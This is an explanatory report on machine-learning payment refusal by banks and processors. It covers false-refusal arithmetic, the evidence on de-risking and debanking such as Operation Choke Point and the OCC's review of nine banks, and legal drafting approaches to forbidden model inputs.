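# Automated payment refusal by AI and the limits of banning model inputs

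## How a payment gets refused, and what counts as a wrongful refusal

Banks, card networks and payment firms decide within seconds whether to let a payment through, and many now rely on a score that a machine-learning model computes from the payment's details. Most payments receive no human review before the decision. People who worry about unfair refusals often propose banning the model from using certain traits, such as religion, political opinion or lawful line of business. Does excluding a trait from the model's inputs prevent refusals based on that trait?

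A banned feature is a trait or data field that a rule forbids a model to use. A proxy is a permitted input, or set of inputs, that reveals a banned feature, as a postcode can reveal ethnicity. De-risking means cutting off or restricting whole categories of customers instead of managing the risk of each. Debanking means denying or withdrawing financial services from a person or organisation. In recent American usage, it refers especially to doing so over beliefs or lawful business. In most known cases of de-risking or debanking, people in banks made decisions about accounts, so applying the lessons to a model that refuses single payments requires a separate argument.

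### A card payment and a bank transfer

Suppose a customer buys a €240 coat from an online shop and pays by card. Four firms handle the payment request, and any of them can stop it.

The shop's own fraud tool acts first. It has data on the basket, the delivery address, the email address, the device and the customer's history with that shop, but usually not on what the customer buys elsewhere. The processor, which carries the shop's card payments to the card networks, works for many shops and can connect events across them. Stripe's *AI in payment processing*, a processor's account of its own business, gives the example of a new email address, a device that someone has used to make small test payments at several businesses, and a delivery address that does not match the billing region. The combination produces a high risk score, although each signal means little alone.

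The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, comes next. It handles traffic from many banks and merchants, but for each payment it holds little more than the card number, amount, time and merchant. Networks influence refusals mostly by selling risk scores and tools to banks, a role that Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) describes. They can also decline a payment on a bank's behalf when the bank's systems are down.

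The customer's bank makes the final decision. It knows the most about the person (name, age, address, salary, years of past payments) but rather little about the purchase. It receives the merchant's name and a code for the merchant's line of business, but normally not what was bought. By this point, the bank has usually screened its cardholders against official sanctions lists, and the processor or its partner bank has screened the merchants.

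When a payment is refused, the shop often gets only a generic code, and the customer may be unable to tell which of the four firms was responsible. A ban on inputs that binds only the bank leaves the other three free to use the trait. If the bank then buys a score from a network or processor, that score can bring the trait's influence back into the bank's own decision.

Suppose the same customer uses a banking app to send €900 to a relief charity abroad, with no shop or card network involved. The bank's fraud model uses the login, the device, the amount compared with the customer's habits, and whether the payee is new. The bank also has the payee's name and the free-text reference line, where the customer may have written that the money is going to a mosque, a political party or a trade union. A sanctions filter compares the names, countries and banks in the payment message with official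 lists, and a near match stops the payment until someone clears it. The money may also pass through correspondent banks, which are intermediaries that hold accounts for other banks. Each runs its own filter and has no information about the sender beyond the message. The receiving bank can also hold or return the money.

Card payments and bank transfers also attract different frauds. In most card fraud, the criminal places the order, often with stolen card details, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. With bank transfers, tricking the payer accounted for more than half of the value stolen. A model that screens transfers therefore has to judge whether a genuine customer is being tricked. Information about who the payee is and how the customer normally behaves helps with that judgment, but it also reveals the most about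 a person's beliefs and associations.

### From inputs to a score, and from a score to a refusal

The older method uses fixed rules, such as refusing any online payment above €1,000 from a device the customer has never used. A person writes each rule, and anyone can read it. If a rule mentions a trait, a person can remove the trait by deleting a line. But a rule strict enough to catch much fraud also refuses payments from many honest customers.

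A learned model is trained on a large file of past payments, each labelled fraudulent or legitimate. A payment is often labelled fraudulent because the cardholder later disputed it. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as they can. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks in workshops with ECB supervisors mainly use neural networks and models built from decision trees to detect fraud.

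A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the device is new or whether the amount is more than three times the customer's average. Each path through the tree ends in a small number that raises or lowers the score. Gradient boosting, a common technique in bank fraud detection, builds many trees in turn, fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs to get a score, say between 0 and 1. For the coat, a new device might raise the score and a familiar delivery address might lower it. A late hour might count only if the device is also new. Because the effect of one input depends on the others, no single line in the model contains all of a trait's influence. Deleting the trait's own field can leave much of that influence in place if the remaining inputs carry the same information.

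The firm picks a threshold, for example 0.90, and refuses payments that score above it. Many firms add a middle band in which the customer has to confirm the payment with a code or in an app. The threshold is a business choice, and staff can change it without changing the model. If the coat purchase scores 0.87, it goes through on Monday but fails on Tuesday if someone lowers the threshold to 0.85 overnight. Firms also run fixed rules alongside the score, so a ban on inputs has to cover both.

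Stripe describes models that update themselves as new data arrives, but the supervisors found that none of the 13 banks allows a model to keep learning after deployment. Auditors at those banks can therefore test the same version that made the refusals, provided the bank has kept it.

More than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by an ECB representative on its supervisory board. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (EBA, 2025) puts the share at 92% for EU banks. Neither figure is specific to fraud control, but the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) allows a narrower estimate. The ten participants that used AI to detect fraud made up about 26% of all the large banks reporting such systems in production, which implies about 38 banks, or roughly 35% of the 110 large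 banks that reported to the ECB for 2024.

Probably more than a third of customers face a learned score today. The one-third figure is from 2024, when use was rising, and it leaves out the processors and card networks that supply scores to banks without their own models.

### Refusals, holds and closures

A refusal is a decision not to carry out a particular payment. A hold temporarily stops a payment or an account while someone checks it. Account closure ends the customer relationship. The difference between a refusal and a hold may not matter to a customer whose rent has not arrived, but a hold gives a person time to review the payment before the outcome is final. A card purchase at a till leaves no time for that review. The ECB found that fraud models at the sampled banks run in real time and send alerts to human investigators. All the banks kept people involved somewhere in the process,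 but at some of them people reviewed decisions afterwards, for instance when a customer complained.

The purpose of the check matters as much as its result, because it determines which laws apply. Fraud control protects the customer and the bank from theft, and the bank can normally tell the customer what it suspects. It often needs to, because the quickest test is to ask whether the customer made the payment.

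To control money laundering, banks look for customers who may be moving the proceeds of crime, usually by examining patterns over weeks or months. A bank that becomes suspicious may file a confidential suspicious activity report with the authorities. A tipping-off rule, which makes it illegal to reveal that such a report exists or is being considered, then limits what the bank may tell the customer.

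Sanctions law prohibits dealings with listed people, organisations and sometimes whole countries, and a bank with a true match has no discretion, however low the fraud score. The typical error is mistaken identity, as when the charity's treasurer shares a name with someone on the list. Sanctions law generally has no tipping-off ban of its own, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for not explaining a refusal.

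A single list of banned features will not work well for these three jobs, because a sanctions filter needs names and countries, but a fraud model that uses them may be using them as proxies for ethnicity or religion.

### Counting false refusals

People call a refusal wrongful either because the payment was legitimate or because the firm refused it over a personal trait of the customer. The first kind is a false refusal, which the card industry calls a "false decline". An honest customer can suffer one for a reason unrelated to any personal trait, such as using a new phone. But if a model does penalise a trait, people with that trait should suffer more false refusals than others, so it helps to count false refusals accurately first.

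In an example where all the numbers are invented, a model screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 800 of the frauds and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the legitimate payments.

| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

The false refusal rate, the share of legitimate payments that the firm refuses, is 0.5%. Yet 4,995 of the 5,795 refusals, about 86%, are false. The bank can therefore truthfully advertise that 99.5% of honest payments go through, even if a consumer group truthfully objects that most refusals hit honest customers.

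Both are right because they divide the same 4,995 by different totals. There are 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so even a tiny error rate on the legitimate side yields more refusals than a high success rate on the fraudulent side. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud that the model catches and *f* the false refusal rate, then

share of refusals that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

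For even half of the refusals to be correct in this example, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

Actual fraud is rarer than one payment in a thousand. The EBA and ECB report that fraud made up 0.014% of card payments and 0.003% of credit transfers by number in the second half of 2024. With the card figure in the formula and everything else unchanged, about 98% of refusals would be false. This is not an estimate for European banks, because the official rates count only fraud that succeeded, so attempts are more frequent, and real false refusal rates may be well below 0.5%. Still, the rarer fraud is, the harder it is for a model to get most of its refusals right.

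A good model can still have a high share of false refusals. Suppose the bank raises the threshold, so that the model catches 600 frauds and wrongly refuses only 0.1% of legitimate payments, or 999. About 62% of refusals are now false. The change spares 3,996 legitimate payments and lets through 200 more frauds, or about 20 payments spared for each extra fraud. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake does and who bears it. A shopper who can use another card loses a minute, while a tenant whose rent payment is refused may lose much more. The EBA and ECB found that in 2024 customers bore around 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers and 38% on card payments, so the threshold that minimises a bank's own losses may not be the best one for its customers.

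The table also assumes that the bank knows whether each payment was fraudulent, and no bank knows this for every payment. Victims usually complain when a firm lets a fraud through, but a customer whose honest payment is refused often just pays some other way, and nothing in the records marks the refusal as a mistake. Firms therefore tend to undercount false refusals, and a model trained on those records gets little correction for these mistakes.

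An overall rate also doesn't show whose payments are wrongly refused. Suppose one group makes 10% of the legitimate payments in the original example, with its 4,995 false refusals. If that group's false refusal rate is 2.3% and everyone else's is 0.3%, the overall rate is still 0.5%, but the group suffers 46% of the false refusals. Only a breakdown by group would reveal this. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), about two-thirds of the 352 participating financial firms were not monitoring their AI for bias or discrimination. The survey covers all uses of AI in finance, not just payments. Firms volunteered to take part, and those less advanced in AI were probably less likely to reply, so the true share could well be higher.

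## What the record of de-risking and debanking shows

Unlike scoring models, bank staff often write down why they drop or reject a customer. The files that official inquiries have collected are therefore some of the best evidence of why banks turn people away, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

### Correspondent banks, remittance firms and charities

A bank in a small country that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs an account at a larger bank, called a correspondent, and in the 2010s many larger banks closed such accounts. For *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), the World Bank surveyed banking authorities and banks around the world. About half of the authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) used payment-message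 data and found that the number of active correspondents fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Banks retreated furthest from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, which suggests they were responding to real risk, at least at the country level. Honest exporters in those countries also lost the service.

A bank can drop a customer it neither dislikes nor suspects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small charity pays a bank $800 a year in fees and makes ten transfers a year to a conflict zone, each of which costs $60 in staff time to check. That leaves $200. If the bank also estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $5 million penalty, the expected cost is $500, and the bank can expect to lose $300 a year on the account. A closer investigation might lower the risk, but it would cost more than the account brings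 in, so it is cheaper for the bank to close every account of that type.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed banks in the region along the Mexican border. In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), it estimated that about 80% of banks there limited or did not offer accounts to certain kinds of customers because those customers drew heavier anti-money-laundering oversight.

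Remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings home, were among the first to lose their bank accounts. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer businesses in Britain that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia, was one of them. It won a temporary injunction in the High Court and later settled. Barclays said that some firms lacked adequate checks against money laundering. It did not have to show that Dahabshiil had laundered money, because it was applying a new standard to a whole line of business.

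*Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) reports a survey of a random sample of 305 American nonprofits that work abroad. Two-thirds had some difficulty with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37%, while only about 6% had lost an account. Counting only closures would therefore miss most of the problems they reported. However, the survey recorded only the charities' side, and a charity usually can't tell whether a transfer was delayed because of a sanctions match, a suspicious pattern or a correspondent bank's general reluctance to handle payments to the destination country.

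The evidence on Muslim customers is similarly uncertain. In 2014 HSBC told the Finsbury Park Mosque in London that its account fell outside the bank's "risk appetite", and gave no further reason. The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, an American research organisation that studies Muslim communities, found in a poll that more than a quarter of Muslim respondents had faced difficulties with a bank, a much higher share than in the general public. Prejudice could produce that gap, but so could rules that never mention religion, since Muslim charities often work in Syria, Yemen or Somalia, and common Muslim names produce more near matches on sanctions lists. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare customers of different religions who send similar payments to similar places, but banks seldom record religion.

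### Operation Choke Point

In the de-risking cases, banks were usually guessing what their supervisors would punish. Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice began in 2013, is the best-known case in which critics accused the government of telling banks what it would punish.

The department wanted to stop fraudulent merchants by cutting off their access to the payment system. Its lawyers sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors, looking for those that had ignored warning signs about a merchant, such as a high share of debits returned by customers' banks. A bank that kept serving such a merchant could face a civil penalty. This was a reasonable way to find fraud, because the return rate is based on the payments themselves.

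The trouble came from a list published in 2011 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many American banks. The list named about 30 kinds of merchant that the FDIC associated with high-risk activity. It included Ponzi schemes alongside lawful businesses such as ammunition sellers, coin dealers, payday lenders and tobacco shops. A bank that wanted to avoid a subpoena could measure each merchant's return rate, or it could stop serving everyone on the list, which took far less work.

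Investigators disagreed about how much pressure Operation Choke Point had put on banks. In 2014, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee cited internal Justice Department documents and concluded that the department was cutting legitimate businesses off from banking. The department's ethics office found in 2015 that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful businesses. That same year, the FDIC's inspector general called the agency's role in the operation inconsequential, but also found that the FDIC's list of high-risk merchant categories and the publicity around the operation had led some bankers to believe the agency wanted them to drop those merchants. The FDIC had withdrawn the list in 2014, and the Justice Department told Congress in 2017 that the operation was over.

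These findings can be reconciled, because a regulator can cause a refusal without ordering it if banks expect that serving the customer will bring a harder inspection. The Consumer Finance Podcast's *The Trump Administration’s Debanking Initiative* (2025), produced by a law firm, describes how this worked in ordinary supervision. Examiners considered reputation risk as part of a bank's inspection and expressed concern about customers in certain industries. Or they cited compliance failures or heightened credit risk, which made the bank spend more on overseeing those customers. Either way, the bank made the final decision and would record it as a business judgment.

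It is much less certain how often examiners did this for political reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Debanking Order Puts Banks, Regulators in Awkward Spot* found little evidence that the federal agencies forced banks to drop businesses solely for ideological reasons. That finding doesn't rule out cases where ideology was one reason among several, and an examiner with a political motive would have had little reason to write it down.

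### Four cases among 34 British firms

Britain's inquiry began with the case of the politician Nigel Farage, whose accounts the private bank Coutts, part of NatWest, decided to close in 2023. An internal paper said that his public views were "at odds with our position as an inclusive organisation". NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith to investigate. The firm concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, because Farage no longer met the bank's financial criteria. It also found that concern about how his views affected the bank's reputation had supported the decision.

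The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, asked 34 banks, building societies and payment firms about the accounts they had refused, suspended or closed between July 2022 and June 2023. In *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), it reported that no firm said it had closed an account primarily because of a customer's political views. The most common reasons for closure were dormancy and concerns about financial crime. Firms had recorded four cases and four complaints as concerning a customer's opinions, but when the regulator followed up, other explanations emerged, such as abusive behaviour towards staff.

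The low count of eight entries from 34 firms in a year may not be reliable, because the FCA relied on what firms told it and the firms recorded their reasons inconsistently. The FCA said it needed to do more work before it could be sure. Firms could also give only one primary reason, and on Travers Smith's account the Farage closure would be recorded as commercial. A bank could let customers' opinions make the difference in hundreds of marginal cases and still truthfully report that opinion was never the primary reason.

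Broad categories can hide as much as missing ones. In early 2024 several large banks told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that they had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in the previous year. They attributed more than 4,000 of these closures to "risk appetite", the phrase HSBC had used to the mosque. It means that the bank did not want the risk, but does not identify the risk. The government has since lengthened the notice customers get before a closure, but no one can tell from such a code whether a firm treated people fairly.

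### Nine American banks

The largest collection of written reasons comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. In August 2025 President Trump, who had accused banks of turning away conservatives, ordered federal regulators to investigate debanking. The OCC asked the nine largest banks it supervises for documents on their policies and decisions since 2020.

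Its first results, *Preliminary Findings from the OCC’s Review of Large Banks’ Debanking Activities* (OCC, 2025), concerned policies. Between 2020 and 2023 the banks had restricted nine sectors:

- oil and gas in the Arctic
- coal
- firearms
- private prisons
- payday lending and debt collection
- tobacco and e-cigarettes
- adult entertainment
- political parties and campaign committees
- digital assets

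Some banks stated their motive openly in their policies. One singled out sectors with "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny", and another restricted activities that were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". Neither phrase refers to the risk that a customer will default or launder money.

The findings are narrower than a list of nine sectors suggests. The OCC counted a policy as a restriction if it required extra review and approval, even when the bank then gave that approval. Many of the restrictions, including most of those on coal and Arctic drilling, applied to financing, and a bank that won't lend for a new mine may still process its payroll. The banks often gave financial crime as their reason for restricting digital assets.

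Several banks had vaguer rules that are more relevant to automated systems. One said that customers "previously or currently subject to negative media and/or controversy" might need closer review. Parts of another bank required closer review of customers that had experienced community demonstrations or strikes. These rules don't mention any belief or industry, but an organisation with a contested cause is far more likely than a bakery to attract hostile coverage. Anyone checking a model's inputs against a list of forbidden traits would see a count of negative news stories as acceptable.

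In October 2026 the OCC reported on individual cases and extended the period covered to September 2025. It had searched nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 50,000 documents, or 420,000 pages, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), which carries the agency's announcement. All nine banks had policies that "may have led to" customers being denied services or given less access because of their beliefs or lawful business. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, went further, calling the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated.

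Individual cases support the claim that banks rejected customers over politics. In 2021, PNC declined a media company's request for a line of credit after employees objected to its conservative owners. One employee wrote that the owners' public views were "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) also describes refusals on both sides of politics at Capital One, which turned away organisations that supported abortion rights, a public education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats, and a gun rights organisation.

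Other cases are harder to interpret. TD Bank raised concerns about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that had applied for a federal pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify, so its views may have made no difference. Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the reputational risks had hardly changed, so the bank seems to have been responding more to who was in power than to a belief about prisons. Wells Fargo wrote in an internal review of a firearms business that under the Biden administration banks "could face greater supervisory pressure" to move away from the industry (quoted from the report in Devine, 2026, *Major banks closed accounts of MAGA, pro-life and other conservative groups*).

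JPMorgan repeatedly declined commercial services to a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's political orientation. A model trained on those records would have no field for politics, as a ban on political inputs would require. But the records would still include the refusals and everything else the bank knew about the retailer, so the model could learn to treat similar businesses the same way.

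WePay, a JPMorgan business that processed payments for merchants, closed the account of a shop selling Trump merchandise, saying it promoted "hate, violence, or racial intolerance". According to Devine, WePay's screening system regularly flagged terms such as "MAGA" and "America First" in merchants' profiles, websites and transaction information. WBAP's *Federal Review Finds JPMorgan Unit Screened For ‘MAGA,’ Religious Terms* (2026) reports that the system also screened for religious terms and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has opened its own investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *US banks investigated over accusations of political, religious discrimination* reports that JPMorgan told CBS News it has since shut WePay down.

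Of the systems in the American findings, WePay's comes closest to a model that infers politics. It flagged merchants by the words in ordinary business data, so it needed no field marked "political opinion". Being flagged is not the same as being refused, and the reports do not give the number of flagged merchants that lost their accounts or the number of payments that failed as a result. But when a processor drops a merchant, every later purchase through that account fails, including purchases by customers whom nobody screened.

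In the second payments case, Wells Fargo pressed a payment processor to drop a religious nonprofit because of its views on same-sex marriage. The nonprofit may have had no relationship with Wells Fargo. A rule that bound only the processor would not have applied to Wells Fargo, where the decision came from.

### How much weight the American findings can bear

The OCC acknowledged that it could not fully measure how many customers had been debanked or how much it had harmed them. The figure of nearly 100,000 is the number of complaints the agency searched, so it doesn't measure either. Even a count of well-founded complaints would leave out customers who never learned why a bank had turned them down. That count would also need to be compared with the number of similar customers the banks accepted.

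The president had announced the conclusion of the OCC's review before it began, and in January 2026 he sued JPMorgan for closing his own accounts, which the bank denies was political. Experts interviewed for *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026), in the trade publication Compliance Week, saw political motives in the report and called reputation risk "very real". A political motive gives more reason to doubt the selection of cases than the quotations from bank files, which would be damaging whoever had collected them. That doubt is weaker because the OCC included liberal organisations among the victims.

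*OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, points out that the agency's findings do not mention the part that bank regulators had played. Many of the practices the agency condemned appear consistent with the reputation risk criteria that examiners had been using. JPMorgan made a similar point in reply to the October report, agreeing with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the whole industry too cautious. It also said that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it had improved its practices. Most of the other banks referred questions to their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, which welcomed the shift of supervision towards "material financial risk". By then, the OCC and FDIC had removed reputation risk from their supervision, in a rule finalised in April 2026.

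Joseph Lynyak, a banking lawyer quoted in American Banker's *Banks in a bind as regulators operationalize debanking order*, calls debanking a "red herring" because federal banking law does not oblige a bank to serve any particular customer. His argument is about what the law should require and does not dispute the facts in the files. The advocacy group Public Citizen defends the use of reputation as a measure of risk, citing Credit Suisse, which failed in 2023 after repeated scandals had lost it the trust of customers and investors. But those scandals were the bank's own, so the example shows that a bad reputation can bring down a bank without showing that an account for a T-shirt shop could give a bank a bad reputation.

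The hardest dispute concerns compliance. Banks must check their customers for signs of financial crime, and the OCC accepts that this can justify turning someone away. It also warned that a bank could use compliance as a "pretext" for refusing a customer for other reasons. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two kinds of refusal apart because both carry the same code, and where a suspicious activity report is involved, the bank may be unable to explain its decision. The PNC case came to light because an employee wrote down the real objection, and without that record the examiners would have had no evidence of it.

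### Which causes survive automation

The reasons in these files fall into four groups that often overlap: written policy, staff discretion, fear of regulators and the cost of compliance. A model that scores payments would treat each differently.

A bank's written policy carries over unchanged to an automated system. If a bank decides to avoid firearms dealers, a line of code can refuse every payment with their merchant code more consistently than any employee would. A ban on inputs works best against this kind of rule, because someone can find the line and delete it. The WePay terms were such a rule, assuming a person had typed them into a list. A model trained on the text of merchants' websites could learn to penalise the same words without anyone listing them.

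Automation has the most to offer where staff have discretion. *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026) reports a press conference at which Gould described how executives' decisions to avoid certain industries had grown into bureaucracies that let employees cut off customers, or create "procedural frictions" with the same effect. No employee sees a card payment before the model scores it, so none can object to the shopper's politics at that point. But frictions are easy to automate. A model that sends one group's payments to the confirmation step twice as often as everyone else's may drive those customers away without refusing any payments.

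A model can also learn bank staff's past discretionary judgments from its training data, and how much it does so depends on who supplied the labels. In card fraud, the label is usually a cardholder's dispute, which has little to do with a bank employee's opinion of the merchant. Money laundering rarely has a victim to report it, so the label tends to be an analyst's earlier decision that something looked suspicious. If analysts were quicker to suspect transfers to mosques, a model trained to predict their decisions would learn to flag those transfers more readily, and the bank could then describe the result as the output of a neutral system.

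Of the motives for refusing payments, fear of regulators is the one automation is most likely to hide. If an examiner criticises a bank's controls on foreign transfers, a manager might respond by lowering the score at which the system blocks them from 0.90 to 0.85. More transfers would then fail, many of them from migrants and relief charities, even though the model's inputs hadn't changed. The file might show only the new threshold, whereas at Wells Fargo the fear of supervisors was stated in writing.

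The cost of compliance is the only cause that automation might reduce. If software cut the cost of checking each of the charity's ten transfers from $60 to $10, the account in the earlier example would make the bank $200 a year instead of losing it $300, and the bank would have a reason to keep it. Customers whom banks drop only because they are expensive to check would probably benefit a lot. But automation also lets the bank keep the charity's account open and refuse its riskier transfers one at a time. A count of account closures would then show an improvement even if the relief money still didn't arrive.

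Some direct evidence shows that pressure on banks affects individual payments. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) examined payments to and from countries that had been put on a public list of high-risk places by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. After a country was listed, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. The data don't separate payments that banks refused from those that senders abandoned or sent by another route. Still, this fall and the charities' 37% figure for delayed transfers make it hard to argue that de-risking is limited to closing accounts.

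The record of de-risking and debanking applies best to bank transfers, especially those that cross borders and pass through filters for money laundering and sanctions. Banks have the same incentives there that led them to close accounts, and the payee's name and the reference line give a model plenty of information it can use. The record applies much less well to card purchases that a fraud model refuses. The bank wants legitimate sales to go through and has no particular reason to fear bad publicity over a single purchase, and no bank in the OCC's cases turned a customer away because of a fraud score. If a card model refuses one group's payments more often, the likelier cause is a pattern in its data that no one at the bank chose or noticed.

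## Writing the list of forbidden features

A rule against unfair payment refusals can control the data that goes into a model, the reasons behind a refusal, or the results for different groups of customers. A rule about data can list the data a model may not use or the only data it may use. Existing law has examples of all four approaches, although legislators wrote most of them with loans, bank accounts or bank examiners in mind.

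### Banning named inputs

The simplest version might read:

> A payment firm shall not use a person's religion, ethnic origin, political opinion or lawful line of business as an input to any model or rule that refuses or holds payments.

An inspector would ask for the list of fields each model receives and the fixed rules that run alongside it, then check both for the four traits. A bank with a rule that refuses every payment to a gun shop would fail immediately.

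American lenders have worked under a clause like this for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B, which it amended in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026). The official commentary lets lenders use age in a statistically sound credit score if it doesn't count against older applicants, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable".

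A bank could satisfy the sample clause without changing anything. Banks rarely record religion, so most could immediately certify that their models do not use it. The model would still receive the payee's name and the reference line of a transfer to a mosque. A firm that did use a banned trait could keep using it at a step before the model. One team might sort merchants into "risk tiers", partly by line of business, and pass only the tier to the model. Or the firm might buy a score from a supplier that uses the trait.

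A drafter can define "use" to include fields computed from a banned trait, purchased scores, and the choice of thresholds. The definition should also allow testing. If a bank is barred from holding data on religion for any purpose, nobody can compare how its model treats customers of different religions. Regulation B, for example, lets lenders use some otherwise forbidden information to test themselves but not to judge an applicant.

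### Allowing only named inputs

The opposite approach puts the burden on the firm to find its data on the list:

> A model that screens payments for fraud may process only the payment's amount, currency and time, the device, the payer's account history and the payee's account number.

If the law lists permitted features instead, the inspector checks every field in the model against that list. Any field not on it is a breach, even if no legislator had thought of it. A bank that wanted to add customers' social media posts would have to get the law changed first.

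The EU has taken this approach in its Payment Services Regulation. In April 2026 the Council's secretariat sent the final compromise text to member states' representatives for confirmation, with formal adoption still to follow. Article 83 of that text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026), provides that fraud monitoring by the payer's bank "shall be limited to the following data, insofar as necessary":

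- information on the payer, including typical behaviour when using login details
- the payment account and its transaction history
- the transaction, including its amount, currency, time and payee identifier
- session data, such as the range of internet addresses
- device data
- information on the payee
- information from other payment firms under fraud-sharing arrangements

The payee's bank has a shorter list, which includes the payer's name.

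Most of these categories are very broad. "Information on the payee" could mean an account number or everything a bank can find out about a mosque. A transaction history can include years of donations to a church or a political party. A bank could therefore assign each of its existing fields to one of the seven categories and keep using them all. The words "insofar as necessary" are a stronger safeguard, since they let an inspector demand a reason for each field. But a bank could justify a field by showing that it helps catch slightly more fraud, and many fields would pass that test when there are millions of past payments to learn from.

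A list of specific fields would be harder to evade, but it would be slow to change when criminals change their methods. If it kept the model from using the payee as an input, it would also make scams that trick the payer harder to detect.

The text also doesn't forbid the use of sensitive data. Article 80 permits payment firms, card schemes and processors to process the "special categories" of data defined in EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership. They may do so "to the extent necessary" to provide payment services and to comply with the regulation, which requires fraud monitoring among other things. Some permission makes practical sense, since a bank can't send money to a mosque without processing the mosque's name. The text requires safeguards such as encryption or pseudonyms, limits on reusing the data, staff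 training and records of who has looked at it. An inspector could confirm that all of these are in place and still not know whether transfers to mosques fail more often than others.

Information sharing creates another way around the list. Article 83a requires payment firms to exchange information when they have "objectively justified reasons" to suspect a user of fraud. If one bank's analysts were too quick to suspect a Somali remittance firm, their warning would reach other banks as a permitted input. A bank may not end its "business relationship" with a customer solely because of such a warning without assessing it first, but this protection does not clearly extend to the refusal of a single payment.

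The list in Article 83 applies to the payer's and payee's payment firms, so it does not directly limit what a card network puts into a score it sells them. The list also covers only fraud, while monitoring for money laundering falls under a separate EU regulation, whose Article 76 has its own provisions on data.

### Banning reasons

A third kind of clause leaves the data alone:

> A payment firm shall not refuse or hold a payment because of a person's religious or political beliefs, or because it disapproves of a lawful business.

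Here the inspector spends less time on the model and more on the people around it. The inspector reads policies, emails and records of meetings where staff changed a threshold, and compares the treatment of similar customers.

President Trump's August 2025 Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting someone's access to financial services, or worsening the terms, because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the provider "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". The definition covers "financial services" of all kinds, and another part of the order specifically mentions payment processing.

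The words "directly or indirectly" in the definition describe how a firm restricts access, and don't by themselves extend the definition to proxies. The firm must still have acted "on the basis of" a belief or a disfavoured business. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reads the definition as excluding decisions based on risk. The order calls for "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses", and a fraud score appears to fit that description well, because the model scores each payment separately, applies the same calculation to everyone and estimates risk. A bank could therefore add that phrase to its existing policy without changing the model.

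Customers can't sue under the order because it instructs federal agencies and expressly creates no right enforceable against the government or anyone else. Regulators may punish a bank only if its conduct also violates an existing law.

State laws can bind banks directly. Florida's 2023 law treats it as an unsafe and unsound practice for a financial institution to deny or cancel services because of a person's political opinions, religious beliefs, or any factor that is not a "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based standard". It also bans one type of input, any "social credit score" that includes factors such as lawful gun ownership or work in the fossil fuel industry. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2024 that applies to the largest institutions. A learned score is quantitative, and its owner will say that it is impartial, so the Florida wording would more easily catch a manager who refuses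 gun shops out of dislike than a model that gives them poor scores. Lawyers could also dispute whether refusing one payment amounts to denying a service, and whether federal law overrides these statutes for national banks.

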